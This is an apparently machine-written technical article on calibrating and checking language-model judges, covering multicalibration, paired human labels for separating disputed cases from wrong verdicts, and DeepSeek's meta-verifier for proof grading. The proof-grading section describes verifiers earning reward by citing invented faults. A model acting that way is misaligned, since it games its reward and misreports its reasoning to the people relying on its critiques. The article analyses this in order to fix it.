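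In software, such a stack can be a list of rules. The implementation described in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) records each correction as it makes it, then applies the whole list, in order, to every new prediction. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves a result that a developer could use to decide when to stop adding corrections. The result concerns corrections that use one test but can change each stated probability by a different amount. If no such correction would lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the remaining violation is at most √0.0001 = 0.01.

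### Why each layer needs fresh labels

The inequality assumes that every violation is real. A layer that searches the same labels as the layers below it may find a pattern that arose by chance, and correcting for that pattern can raise the loss on new cases.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain why this is a particular problem for multicalibration. Its groups depend on the current predictions, for example "mathematics questions that the judge gives 0.7". Each correction changes the predictions and so creates new groups, which the developer could not have listed in advance.

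Collecting new labels for every layer is the simple solution, but it requires a lot of them. For the judge in the example, it takes about 340 labels for a violation of 0.05 to be two standard errors above zero. A starting loss of 0.21 allows up to 84 corrections of that size, which would require more than 28,000 labels.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample instead, but limit what the algorithm can learn from it. The algorithm submits its current estimate for a group. If the estimate is close to the group's average outcome in the sample, the system confirms only that it is close. Otherwise, the system returns an approximate average. They do this with methods from differential privacy, which add noise so that the results depend little on any one case.

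Even the best methods need more labels for multicalibration than for ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε³ when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For ordinary calibration it grows as 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. With a fixed number of groups the rate is again 1/ε², but the simple method behind this result estimates a separate average for every combination of groups, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

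Labels reserved for later corrections can't be used to train the original predictor. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which, on some tasks, models trained with ordinary calibration methods were better multicalibrated than models that had part of their data held back for corrections.

### Tests on tables, images and language-model judges

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between loss prediction and multicalibration on two tabular datasets, one on credit card defaults and one on bank marketing. They trained six kinds of base predictor, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and four kinds of loss predictor. Each loss predictor received the input and the base predictor's probability. The experiments involved no language models.

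The experiments measured calibration in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. The multicalibration error was the calibration error in the worst subgroup. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the base predictor had a larger multicalibration error. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated, it was negligible even within subgroups.

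These results fit the theorem but don't test it exactly. The theorem concerns tests built from the loss predictors, while the experiments used a short list of subgroups chosen in advance.

Rabanser and Papernot ran a similar experiment on image classifiers, using a small network that took the classifier's last hidden layer as input and predicted its mistakes. On CIFAR-100, this network's advantage grew substantially during training for an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed roughly constant for an ensemble of five classifiers. They plotted the change since the first round of training, so the ensemble's flat line does not necessarily mean the advantage was zero.

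They also argue that a small advantage guarantees a nearly ideal ranking of errors. Their proof does not establish this, because one step drops a factor of 1/*c*, where *c* is coverage. At 5% coverage, that factor is 20.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language-model judges. It treats a bias as a group of answer pairs on which the judge's confidence is systematically wrong, such as pairs where one answer is much longer. The method leaves the judge unchanged and uses human preference labels to learn corrections from the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ.

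When the judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, the corrections raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five datasets. They also reduced log loss, a proper loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, by about 24%. On the largest dataset, which has 73,900 comparisons of answers to safety-related prompts, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%.

Correcting a probability can improve accuracy only if the correction moves it across one half. For example, lowering the probability of answer A from 0.6 to 0.3 changes the verdict from A to B. If 0.3 is right, the chance of a correct verdict rises from 0.3 to 0.7. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that the total gain from such changes is at least what the corrected probabilities imply, minus an allowance for any remaining miscalibration.

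The method also reduced the calibration errors associated with known biases. The median reduction was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favouring answers from the judge's own model family. The best figures for the other bias-correction methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Part of this lead may come from its use of human labels, which some of the other methods do not use. But the method also beat ordinary calibration methods that did use labels on all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

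The method can reduce a bias that developers haven't named, but naming it helps. When the method also received indicators for position, length and model family, the error associated with length fell by a further 32% on average. Without them, the guarantee covers a bias only if the pattern of errors it causes can be detected from the summary of the answers. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups.

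### Where the argument stops

Under squared loss, loss prediction cannot detect errors at *p* = 1/2, because the loss is 0.25 whether *y* is 0 or 1. The self-estimate is therefore always right, even if the probability is badly wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example in which a predictor assigns 1/2 to everyone, although the outcome is certain to be 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. A test that separates the halves finds a violation of 0.5, but no loss predictor can have an advantage under squared loss.

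Probabilities near one half are also hard to audit, because the proof multiplies each error by 1 − 2*p*. The absolute value of this factor is 0.8 at *p* = 0.9 but only 0.1 at *p* = 0.55. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with blind spots at different probabilities. Counting wrong verdicts would also expose the fault in the example, since a judge that always picked A at 1/2 would be right in one half of the population and wrong in the other.

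Many judges give a verdict with no probability, and so have no self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues extend their theory to such models if no fixed relabelling of the outputs would improve them. For a judge that picks A or B, this means its A verdicts and its B verdicts are each right at least half the time. The observed frequencies then serve as the missing probabilities. If people agree with 70% of the judge's A verdicts, each A verdict counts as a stated probability of 0.7 that A is right.

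When an error predictor has information that the model it checks lacks, its advantage doesn't mean the model could have corrected itself. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital using a model that reads X-rays. The hospital also has the patient's history and a doctor's observations, so it may be able to predict the model's errors even if the model makes the best possible use of the X-ray. Similarly, an error predictor that can run code or search the web may have an advantage over a judge that can't. The hospital or operator can still correct the output by combining both sources of information.

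An error predictor's advantage can also last indefinitely if nobody applies the correction. Many operators use judges they cannot retrain, and an error predictor for such a judge may remain useful as long as the judge is in use. Operators can still adjust the judge's output probabilities, as in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*. If they only flag risky verdicts for human review, the judge will keep making the same errors.

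Correction does not remove all expected loss. The corrected judge in the example still has an average squared loss of 0.25 on writing questions. Its probability of 0.5 could mean that people are evenly split on each question or that each question has a clear favourite that the judge can't identify.

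## Telling a wrong verdict from a disputed case

The two possible explanations for the corrected judge's 0.5 on writing questions involve different kinds of uncertainty. If people are evenly split on each question, perhaps because one answer is witty and the other is thorough, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because it comes from the case itself and the judge can't remove it by learning more. If people all agree on each question, but prefer A on half of them and B on the rest, the uncertainty is epistemic, because better information would remove it.

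An operator should treat a wrong verdict differently from a disputed case. When people are evenly split, no judge can give a verdict that reviewers will reliably uphold, so the operator might record a tie. A single human reviewer can correct a wrong verdict if the answer is settled, and a better judge might find that answer without help. In this section, overturning a verdict means that either one human reviewer or a majority of reviewers prefers the other answer or gives a different score.

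### Why it takes two labels

If the operator collects one human label for each writing question, about half the labels will favour A whether people are split on every question or agree on each one, with A the settled answer to half of them. Labelling more questions this way won't distinguish the two cases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray that a patient has a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or they may be a mixture of clear cases that the model can't tell apart. One diagnosis per scan isn't enough to determine which, but adding a second doctor's independent opinion on each scan is.

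The table shows how often each pair of labels would occur on the writing questions.

| | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B | Labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People evenly split on every question | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Every answer settled | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

To put a number on the difference, let *q* be the share of reviewers who prefer A on a given question, and let *m* be the average of *q* over the questions that the judge treats alike. If two reviewers work independently, both prefer A with probability *q*². The variance of *q* across these questions is therefore

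Var(*q*) = E[*q*²] − *m*² = P(both labels are A) − *m*².

The variance is 0.25 − 0.5² = 0 when people are evenly split on every question, and 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25 when every answer is settled. Suppose instead that 80% of people prefer A on half of the questions and 20% prefer it on the other half. Both labels then favour A with probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, and the variance is 0.34 − 0.5² = 0.09.

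The variance is also the amount of squared loss that a better judge could remove. A judge that states *m* on all these questions has an average squared loss of *m*(1 − *m*), which has two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = E[*q*(1 − *q*)] + Var(*q*).

The first part is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. The loss is 0.25 in all three examples, but the epistemic part, which can be removed, is 0, 0.25 and 0.09 respectively.

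The calculation needs reviewers who work independently. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and tends to go along with it, disputed questions will look settled. Running the judge twice can't replace independent reviewers, because it measures the judge's consistency rather than how much people disagree. Reviewers may also agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example about the zeros in 100!, most raters prefer the wrong answer, so pairs of labels would usually agree on it.

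A pair of labels gives little information about a single question, since two reviewers agree half the time even when people are evenly split. The variance describes a group of questions, and an operator who wants to estimate it for smaller groups needs more pairs.

### Predicting when doctors will disagree

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to predict which photographs of the retina doctors would disagree about. The doctors graded each photograph from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and patients with a grade of 3 or above need to see a specialist. Most photographs received one to three grades. On more than 20% of them, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

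Raghu and colleagues compared two methods of predicting how much doctors' grades will disagree. The indirect method is to train a classifier to predict the distribution of the grades, then calculate the expected disagreement from its output. The direct method is to train a model to predict the disagreement itself. One measure of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn from the distribution differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each grade. Another is the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences.

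The paper proves that the indirect method overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. With two possible labels, the chance that two doctors disagree on a case is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that a doctor labels it positive. Suppose the doctors are unanimous on every case and half the cases are positive, but the model can't tell which. The classifier gives 0.5 each time, so the indirect method predicts a 50% chance of disagreement when the true chance is zero. In general, the overestimate is 2Var(*q*), where the variance is taken over cases that look alike to the model and can be estimated from pairs of labels. The direct method doesn't have this bias because it learns the average disagreement among those cases.

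A bias that overestimated every photograph by the same amount would leave the ranking of cases unchanged. But Raghu and colleagues also give an example in which the ranking suffers. Points on a line come from two overlapping groups centred on −1 and 1, and the model is given only each point's distance from zero. Every distance is equally likely to come from either group, so the classifier always gives 0.5 and the indirect method gives every point the same score. Yet points near zero could easily belong to either group, while distant ones almost certainly belong to the nearer group. The direct method can learn this difference from the distance.

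The table gives AUROCs for the photographs, and each cell shows the result for the best version of its method. The improved classifier adds a small network trained only on photographs with several grades.

| What the model predicts | Classifier | Improved classifier | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors disagree | 0.734 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Whether the grades vary widely | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.748 |
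| Whether the majority grade differs from a later consensus | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.810 |

The direct method did better on all three tasks, though its lead over the improved classifier was only 0.015 to 0.042. Hidden information may not fully explain the direct method's advantage. In an experiment with artificially blurred images, where the model's input contained everything that determined the labels, the direct method had AUROCs of 0.880 and 0.853 on two datasets, compared with 0.758 and 0.791 for the indirect method.

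The last row of the table comes closest to predicting an overturned verdict. For each photograph in a separate set, Raghu and colleagues had many individual grades from specialists and a consensus grade that three doctors reached by discussion. The direct models were not trained on consensus grades, but their predictions of disagreement helped identify majority grades that the consensus would overturn. These predictions ranked photographs by how far the individual grades were from the consensus about as well as a sample of five doctors' grades did. The indirect models did as well as a sample of about four.

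These consensus grades also show that whether a case is aleatoric depends on how it is reviewed. Raghu and colleagues present one photograph that every doctor graded 1 and another whose grades varied widely. After discussion, both photographs received a consensus grade of 1. Their paper also cites a tuberculosis study in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20%. Some disagreement therefore comes from inconsistent reading, and a more careful review can remove it.

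A direct predictor of disagreement doesn't predict which answer reviewers will prefer, but it can complement a judge's confidence. If *m* is the judge's probability and *d* is the predicted chance that two reviewers disagree, the formulas above give Var(*q*) = *m*(1 − *m*) − *d*/2. When *m* = 0.5, a *d* of 0.5 means that reviewers are evenly split on each case, while a *d* of 0 means that they agree on each case but the judge can't predict which answer they prefer. This works only if both numbers are calibrated on the same groups of cases.

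### Why single labels reward false certainty

A model could instead report its epistemic uncertainty by giving a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single probability. For a settled question whose answer it doesn't know, it could report that the probability is either 0 or 1, with each equally likely. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains why common ways of training such models don't produce faithful reports of this uncertainty.

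The methods they criticise take an ordinary loss and average it over the reported distribution. With squared loss, if the reported distribution has mean *m* and variance *v*, the average for an outcome *y* is

(*y* − *m*)² + *v*.

A judge that reports "0 or 1, equally likely" has a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while one that reports exactly 0.5, with no doubt about that figure, has a loss of 0.25. Any reported doubt adds to the loss, so training pushes the judge to report none. In Bengs and colleagues' coin-toss example, a model that has seen three heads in four tosses gets the lowest loss by reporting complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.75.

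Developers can counter this by penalizing reports that stray from a chosen starting distribution, but the amount of doubt the model reports then depends partly on that choice. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the analysis to a much wider class of losses and concluded that no loss seems to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty the way proper losses reward honest probabilities.

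When each writing question gets only one label, the split questions and the settled ones produce the same stream of labels, so any loss that rewarded the report "0 or 1" on the settled questions would also reward it on the split ones.

### Training on pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training a model on pairs of labels with an ordinary proper loss. The model predicts the first reviewer's label, then sees it and predicts the second reviewer's. In the paper's analogy, a student who knows the answer gains nothing by copying from a neighbour, so the amount that a model changes its prediction after seeing the first label measures what it didn't know.

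If P(A) is the model's probability that a reviewer picks A, its epistemic variance is

P(A) × [P(second picks A, given that the first picked A) − P(A)].

On the split writing questions, a calibrated judge's probability for A stays at 0.5 after it sees one reviewer pick A, so the variance is 0.5 × 0 = 0. On the settled questions, the probability rises to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the intermediate example, it rises to 0.68, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. These values match the earlier ones.

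Johnson and colleagues prove that the match holds in general. They call a model second-order calibrated if, among the cases it treats alike, the average and variance of *q* equal the model's stated probability and variance. A model has this property exactly when its predictions about pairs of labels are calibrated in the ordinary sense.

This definition also answers an objection from Bengs and colleagues, who argue that epistemic uncertainty has no true value to check a report against because it depends on what a model assumes. Johnson and colleagues define it as the measurable variation in *q* among cases that the model fails to distinguish. The value still depends on the model, since a more discerning one would treat fewer cases alike, but pairs of labels can show whether a given model reports it correctly.

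A calibrated variance also limits how far the judge's probability can be from *q*. On cases where the variance is 0.002, the two are within 0.1 of each other at least 80% of the time, and within 0.2 at least 95% of the time. These limits come from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, and the actual percentages are often higher.

Operators can also check a judge that was never trained on pairs. If the judge states *p* and the two labels are *y*₁ and *y*₂, the product (*y*₁ − *p*)(*y*₂ − *p*) averages (*q* − *p*)², the squared error in the judge's probability. The reviewers work independently, so their individual variation cancels out. The product is always 0.25 on the settled writing questions, but on the split ones it is 0.25 or −0.25 equally often and averages zero. Johnson and colleagues use such products to correct a model's stated variance and obtain valid intervals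 for *q*, without assuming anything about how people's preferences are distributed.

The researchers tested the training method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labeled by at least 50 people. These labels let them estimate *q* for each image and compare the models' predicted variance with their actual squared error. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. All figures in the table are sums over the classes.

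| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks, variance of their predictions | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training with a different network design | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks made much larger errors on the harder task but disagreed with each other no more than before. So their disagreement was a poor guide to how much they had not learned, which matters for anyone who uses disagreement among AI judges as a warning sign. The networks trained on pairs detected most or all of the increase in error, and they classified the original images about as accurately as other networks of the same design.

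Pair training worked less well for longer outputs. Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make statements about the digits of π. Some of its predictions about pairs were impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were off by a factor of 10,000 or more. A judge that chooses between two answers has an easier task because there are only four possible pairs of labels.

### More than two labels

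Pairs of labels can't distinguish all the ways in which people might disagree. For example, a group in which 36% of answers are settled and people are evenly split on the other 64% can have the same variance as the intermediate example, where every question has an 80% majority. If A is the favourite on half of the settled questions, the variance is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 in both groups. Two reviewers then agree on 68% of questions in both, and three are unanimous on 52%. A fourth label distinguishes the groups, because four reviewers split two against two on 15% of questions in the intermediate example and 24% in the other group.

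The difference matters to an operator because a perfect judge would agree with a random reviewer 80% of the time in the first group but only 68% in the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to any number of labels. Their predictor gives a distribution over possible values of *q*. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases with the same prediction, the true values of *q* have that distribution. Since nobody observes *q* directly, they define a version that uses *k* labels per case. A predictor is *k*th-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how often each possible split of the *k* labels occurs. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with *k* = 2 it is the second-order calibration of Johnson and colleagues.

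One of their methods works on an existing model without retraining it or reading its activations:

1. Group cases by the model's stated probability, such as all those between 0.4 and 0.5.
2. Collect *k* independent labels for a sample of cases in each group.
3. For each sampled case, record the share of labels that favour A.
4. Use the resulting distribution of shares as the prediction for every new case in the group.

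If the predictor is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average for each group. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it applies to the group rather than to individual cases. If a group contains equal numbers of split and settled questions, the method gives every question the same mixture of split and settled. Identifying the split questions requires a judge or an error predictor that can tell them from the settled ones.

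Two labels per case are enough to estimate the average of *q*(1 − *q*), the aleatoric part of the squared loss, but other measures need more. For verdicts with two options, the bound on the error in the whole distribution shrinks only as 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of labels per case, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

The number of cases needed depends on how many ways the votes can split. Ahdritz and colleagues' bound gives about 880 cases per group to estimate the distribution of votes to within 0.1, with a 90% chance of success, when each case has two labels and each label has two options. If the labels are scores from 1 to 5, the number rises to about 2,500, and with ten such scores per case it rises to about 139,000. These are worst-case figures, and smaller samples may work in practice.

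Ahdritz and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, with half the images for calibration and half for testing. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as *k* grew, and improved substantially when more than two labels were used. Images whose uncertainty the method rated as mostly epistemic were often unusual, such as objects seen from odd angles, but people identified them easily. Those it rated as mostly aleatoric were generally blurred or otherwise unclear. A few of these looked clear, but the people who labelled them had disagreed.

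### How fast a stated variance can be checked

In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) asked how many pairs it takes to measure second-order calibration. They considered models that state a probability *m* and a variance *v* for an outcome with two options. The calibration error is the average gap between *m* and the observed frequency of A, plus the average gap between *m*² + *v* and the observed frequency of two A labels.

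A model may give a slightly different output for every case, leaving no cases with the same output to average over. Grouping similar outputs solves this, but the result depends on where the group boundaries fall. Ciosek and colleagues instead add a small amount of random noise to the outputs, which makes the observed frequencies vary smoothly with them. With *n* pairs, the error of their estimate shrinks as 1/√*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can do better than 1/√*n*. Checking the variance requires a second label for each case, but ordinary calibration has the same rate in this setting, so the number of cases needed doesn't grow much faster as the permitted error shrinks. The result applies to the model with noise added, so an operator has to use that version.

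The same estimates can correct the model. Suppose a judge outputs a probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. Among cases with this output, 50% of labels favour A, and both labels favour A in 40% of pairs. The corrected variance is 0.40 − 0.5² = 0.15. The judge's output implied that these cases were mostly disputed, but more than half of its expected loss comes from gaps in its knowledge.

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a different standard, epistemic calibration, that needs only one label per case. It applies to models that give a distribution over probabilities. Among all cases that receive the same distribution, the share of A labels must equal the distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. If a judge gave two groups of cases a mean of 0.5, one with a wide spread and one with a narrow spread, and A won 60% of the first group and 40% of the second,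 the judge would fail even though the two errors cancel on average.

But the standard can't show whether the spread is right. A judge that reported "0 or 1, equally likely" on every split writing question would pass, because its mean correctly predicts that half of the labels favour A. Pairs of labels for the same question would reveal the mistake, since the true variance is 0 and the judge reports 0.25. Hoarau's image experiments, in which random forests did worst among the methods the measure was designed for, therefore test something weaker than second-order calibration.

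Hoarau also proves an impossibility theorem showing that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. So if a judge's stated probability is calibrated in this sense, its spread can't improve an error predictor's estimate of whether a single reviewer will overturn the verdict.

The spread can still help predict what a majority will do. Suppose a judge picks A with a calibrated probability of 0.7. The table shows how often reviewers would overturn its verdict.

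| | One reviewer | Majority of five | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of people prefer A on every question | 30% | 16% | Almost 0% |
| People agree on every question, and prefer A on 70% of questions | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An error predictor trained on single labels would give all these verdicts a risk of 0.3. If a large panel reviews them, that estimate is far too high in the first row and exactly right in the second. The spread also indicates whether a reversal will last. A second reviewer always confirms the first one's decision to overturn a verdict on the settled questions, but does so only 30% of the time on the disputed ones.

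### What pooled labels hide about AI judges

Researchers who test AI judges often combine several human ratings into one label, such as the median, and count the judge as wrong when its score differs. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied the effects of this practice on three software benchmarks. One has 1,163 summaries of code with three ratings each, another 400 messages describing code changes with six ratings each, and the third 124 code samples that nine students rated for readability.

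Raters often disagreed about how well a summary covered the code. All three gave the same score to 51% of the Java summaries and 32% of the Python ones. Based on the paper's counts, two randomly chosen raters would agree on about 66% of the Java summaries and 51% of the Python ones. A judge that always gave the median of the three scores would still differ from about 18% of the individual ratings for Java and 27% for Python. Many apparent errors on such benchmarks therefore reflect disagreement among raters, which no judge could avoid.

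Pooling ratings can also make a judge look better than people. In one study, six people rated how well messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages where the ratings differed by at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40 (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But a median is easier to match than one person's rating because it averages out individual quirks. When He and colleagues, who ran the study, compared each rater with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's. When they compared GPT-4 with individual raters, its agreement was still higher than the raters' agreement with one another, by a small but significant 0.07.

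Selecting cases by rater disagreement can also make a judge look misleadingly good. On summaries where all three raters gave different scores for coverage, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the human baseline was close to zero. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human rater beat the baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, a larger lead than GPT-4-turbo had in the same test. Choosing cases because certain people disagreed guarantees that those people will show poor agreement, so anyone else will look better by comparison. An operator who wants to know how a judge does on disputed cases should therefore use one group of reviewers to find the cases and another to check the verdicts.

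Small panels distort results in a similar way. Jung and colleagues found that 82% of annotators sided with the majority when their judge abstained. But whichever side wins counts as the majority, so with three to five annotators, an average of 69% to 75% would side with it even if each one tossed a coin. The abstentions therefore tracked real disputes somewhat better than the 82% suggests.

The judges also make errors on cases that people don't dispute. On messages where all six raters gave the same score, GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.87 for describing the change and 0.58 for explaining the reason. Human agreement on these messages is 1 by construction, but when messages were selected because five raters agreed, the sixth still scored 0.93 and 0.76, significantly above GPT-4. Newer judges, including single models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and systems that combine several AI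 agents, brought no consistent improvement across the benchmarks. An error predictor has most to offer where people agree on the answer and the judge gets it wrong.

He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree. An item with ratings of 1, 3 and 5 may get no weight. This stops disputes from counting as errors, but it does not reward a judge for recognising that an item is disputed. The judges in the study gave scores but did not predict how human ratings would be spread. He and colleagues leave that to future work.

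The main evidence for paired labels comes from Johnson and colleagues, who tested their method on images, synthetic text and a simple navigation game, and from Ahdritz and colleagues, who tested theirs on images. Neither group tested AI judges, so it is unclear how well these methods would work on judges at scale. Existing benchmarks with several ratings per item would allow a first test, but they are small. Even the 1,163 code summaries fall well short of the roughly 2,500 cases per group that Ahdritz and colleagues' bound requires for a five-point scale.

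## Training a model to grade its own grading

Several labels on one case show whether people dispute it, while a grade for the judge's written reasons shows whether a correct verdict was partly luck. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek used such grades to train a second layer of assessment. Their judge, called a verifier, is a model that reads a mathematical proof, writes a critique of its faults and scores the proof. A meta-verifier then grades the critique. A mathematician overturns the verifier's verdict by giving the proof a different score.

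### Right scores with invented faults

The verifier gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The reward was

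*R* = *R*_format · *R*_score, with *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

*R*_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise, *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the mathematician's.

This reward does not depend on the content of the critique. Suppose a proof fails at step 3. A verifier that objects to step 5, which is correct, still earns the full reward if it gives the proof a 0. Anyone who uses the critique to repair the proof will work on the wrong step.

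*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject an invalid proof for wrong or incomplete reasons. Eleven models graded 888 machine-written proofs in university-level mathematics after experts had located the errors. Average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted as correct only if its reasons were sound. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

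### How the critique's grade enters the reward

Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's critiques. A critique got 0 if all the faults it cited were unfounded and 0.5 if only some were. It got 1 if every cited fault was real, the wording was accurate and the score followed from the faults. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to reproduce these grades, then added its grade to the verifier's reward:

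*R* = *R*_format · *R*_score · *R*_meta.

The table shows this for a proof that the mathematicians scored 0.5, assuming the critique has the right layout and the meta-verifier grades it correctly.

| Critique | Verifier's score | *R*_score | *R*_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the real fault | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites the real fault and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
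| Cites only invented faults | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites no faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A verifier that suspected a minor fault but couldn't find it did best under the old reward by inventing one, whereas under the new reward it does better to report no faults. The exception is a proof with a true score of 0, where inventing faults and reporting none both get zero reward.

Shao and colleagues then trained the verifier on both sets of expert grades, so that one model could both grade and check its own grading. Because the same network does both, the check may miss the same errors as the grading. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to judging images, but uses a separate model as the meta-verifier.

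### Who measured the improvement

On proofs held out of training, the average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for critiques that the meta-verifier grades highly, so the average could have risen without the critiques getting better. To rule this out, mathematicians would have to grade critiques from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and Shao and colleagues report no such comparison.

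Shao and colleagues report expert grades for the system's final proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the system's own verification attempts. This is good evidence that the verifier's unanimous acceptances are reliable, although there were few problems. It is only weak evidence about the quality of the critiques, and the researchers didn't compare the system with one that lacked meta-verification. They also write that on problems the model didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs, but they give no count.

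The extra reward may have made the verifier's reasons more trustworthy, but its score accuracy did not change, so a mathematician reviewing its verdicts would be no more likely to uphold them.

Kong and colleagues found that rewarding a verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict slightly improved its verdicts. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested it on 94 held-out proofs labeled by experts. Accuracy on invalid proofs was 67.3% when only the verdict was rewarded and 72.1% when the reasons were rewarded too, a difference of fewer than five proofs. Accuracy on valid proofs was almost the same. Still, this result is better evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, because experts labeled the test proofs.

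The two meta-verifiers also had different tasks. Kong and colleagues' model was given the experts' analysis of each proof and only had to compare the critique with it. Its judgments agreed with those of human assessors 96.7% of the time. Shao and colleagues' model had to determine whether a cited fault was real without an expert analysis to consult.

### Errors that the meta-verifier has to ignore

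Shao and colleagues instruct their meta-verifier to treat a critique that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. This makes sense during training, because *R*_score already penalises missed faults. But it severely limits the meta-verifier as an error predictor, since it can flag wrongful rejections but not wrongful acceptances.

In Kong and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 112 proofs and wrongly rejected 95. Intern-S2-Preview, which they used as the starting point for their own verifier, wrongly accepted 251 and wrongly rejected 17. A meta-verifier with DeepSeek's instructions would have had no grounds to object to the errors missed in the wrongly accepted proofs, which made up 54% of GPT-5.5's wrong verdicts and 94% of Intern's.

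### Replacing the human labels

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find and expert labels took longer to produce. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a fault *m* times, and the critique counts as valid if a majority of these assessments confirm it.
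3. If at least *k* of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique holds up, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, and five critiques find no fault, one gives the proof 0.5 and two give it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both critiques that gave 0, the label is 0, although most critiques found nothing wrong. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no automatic label.

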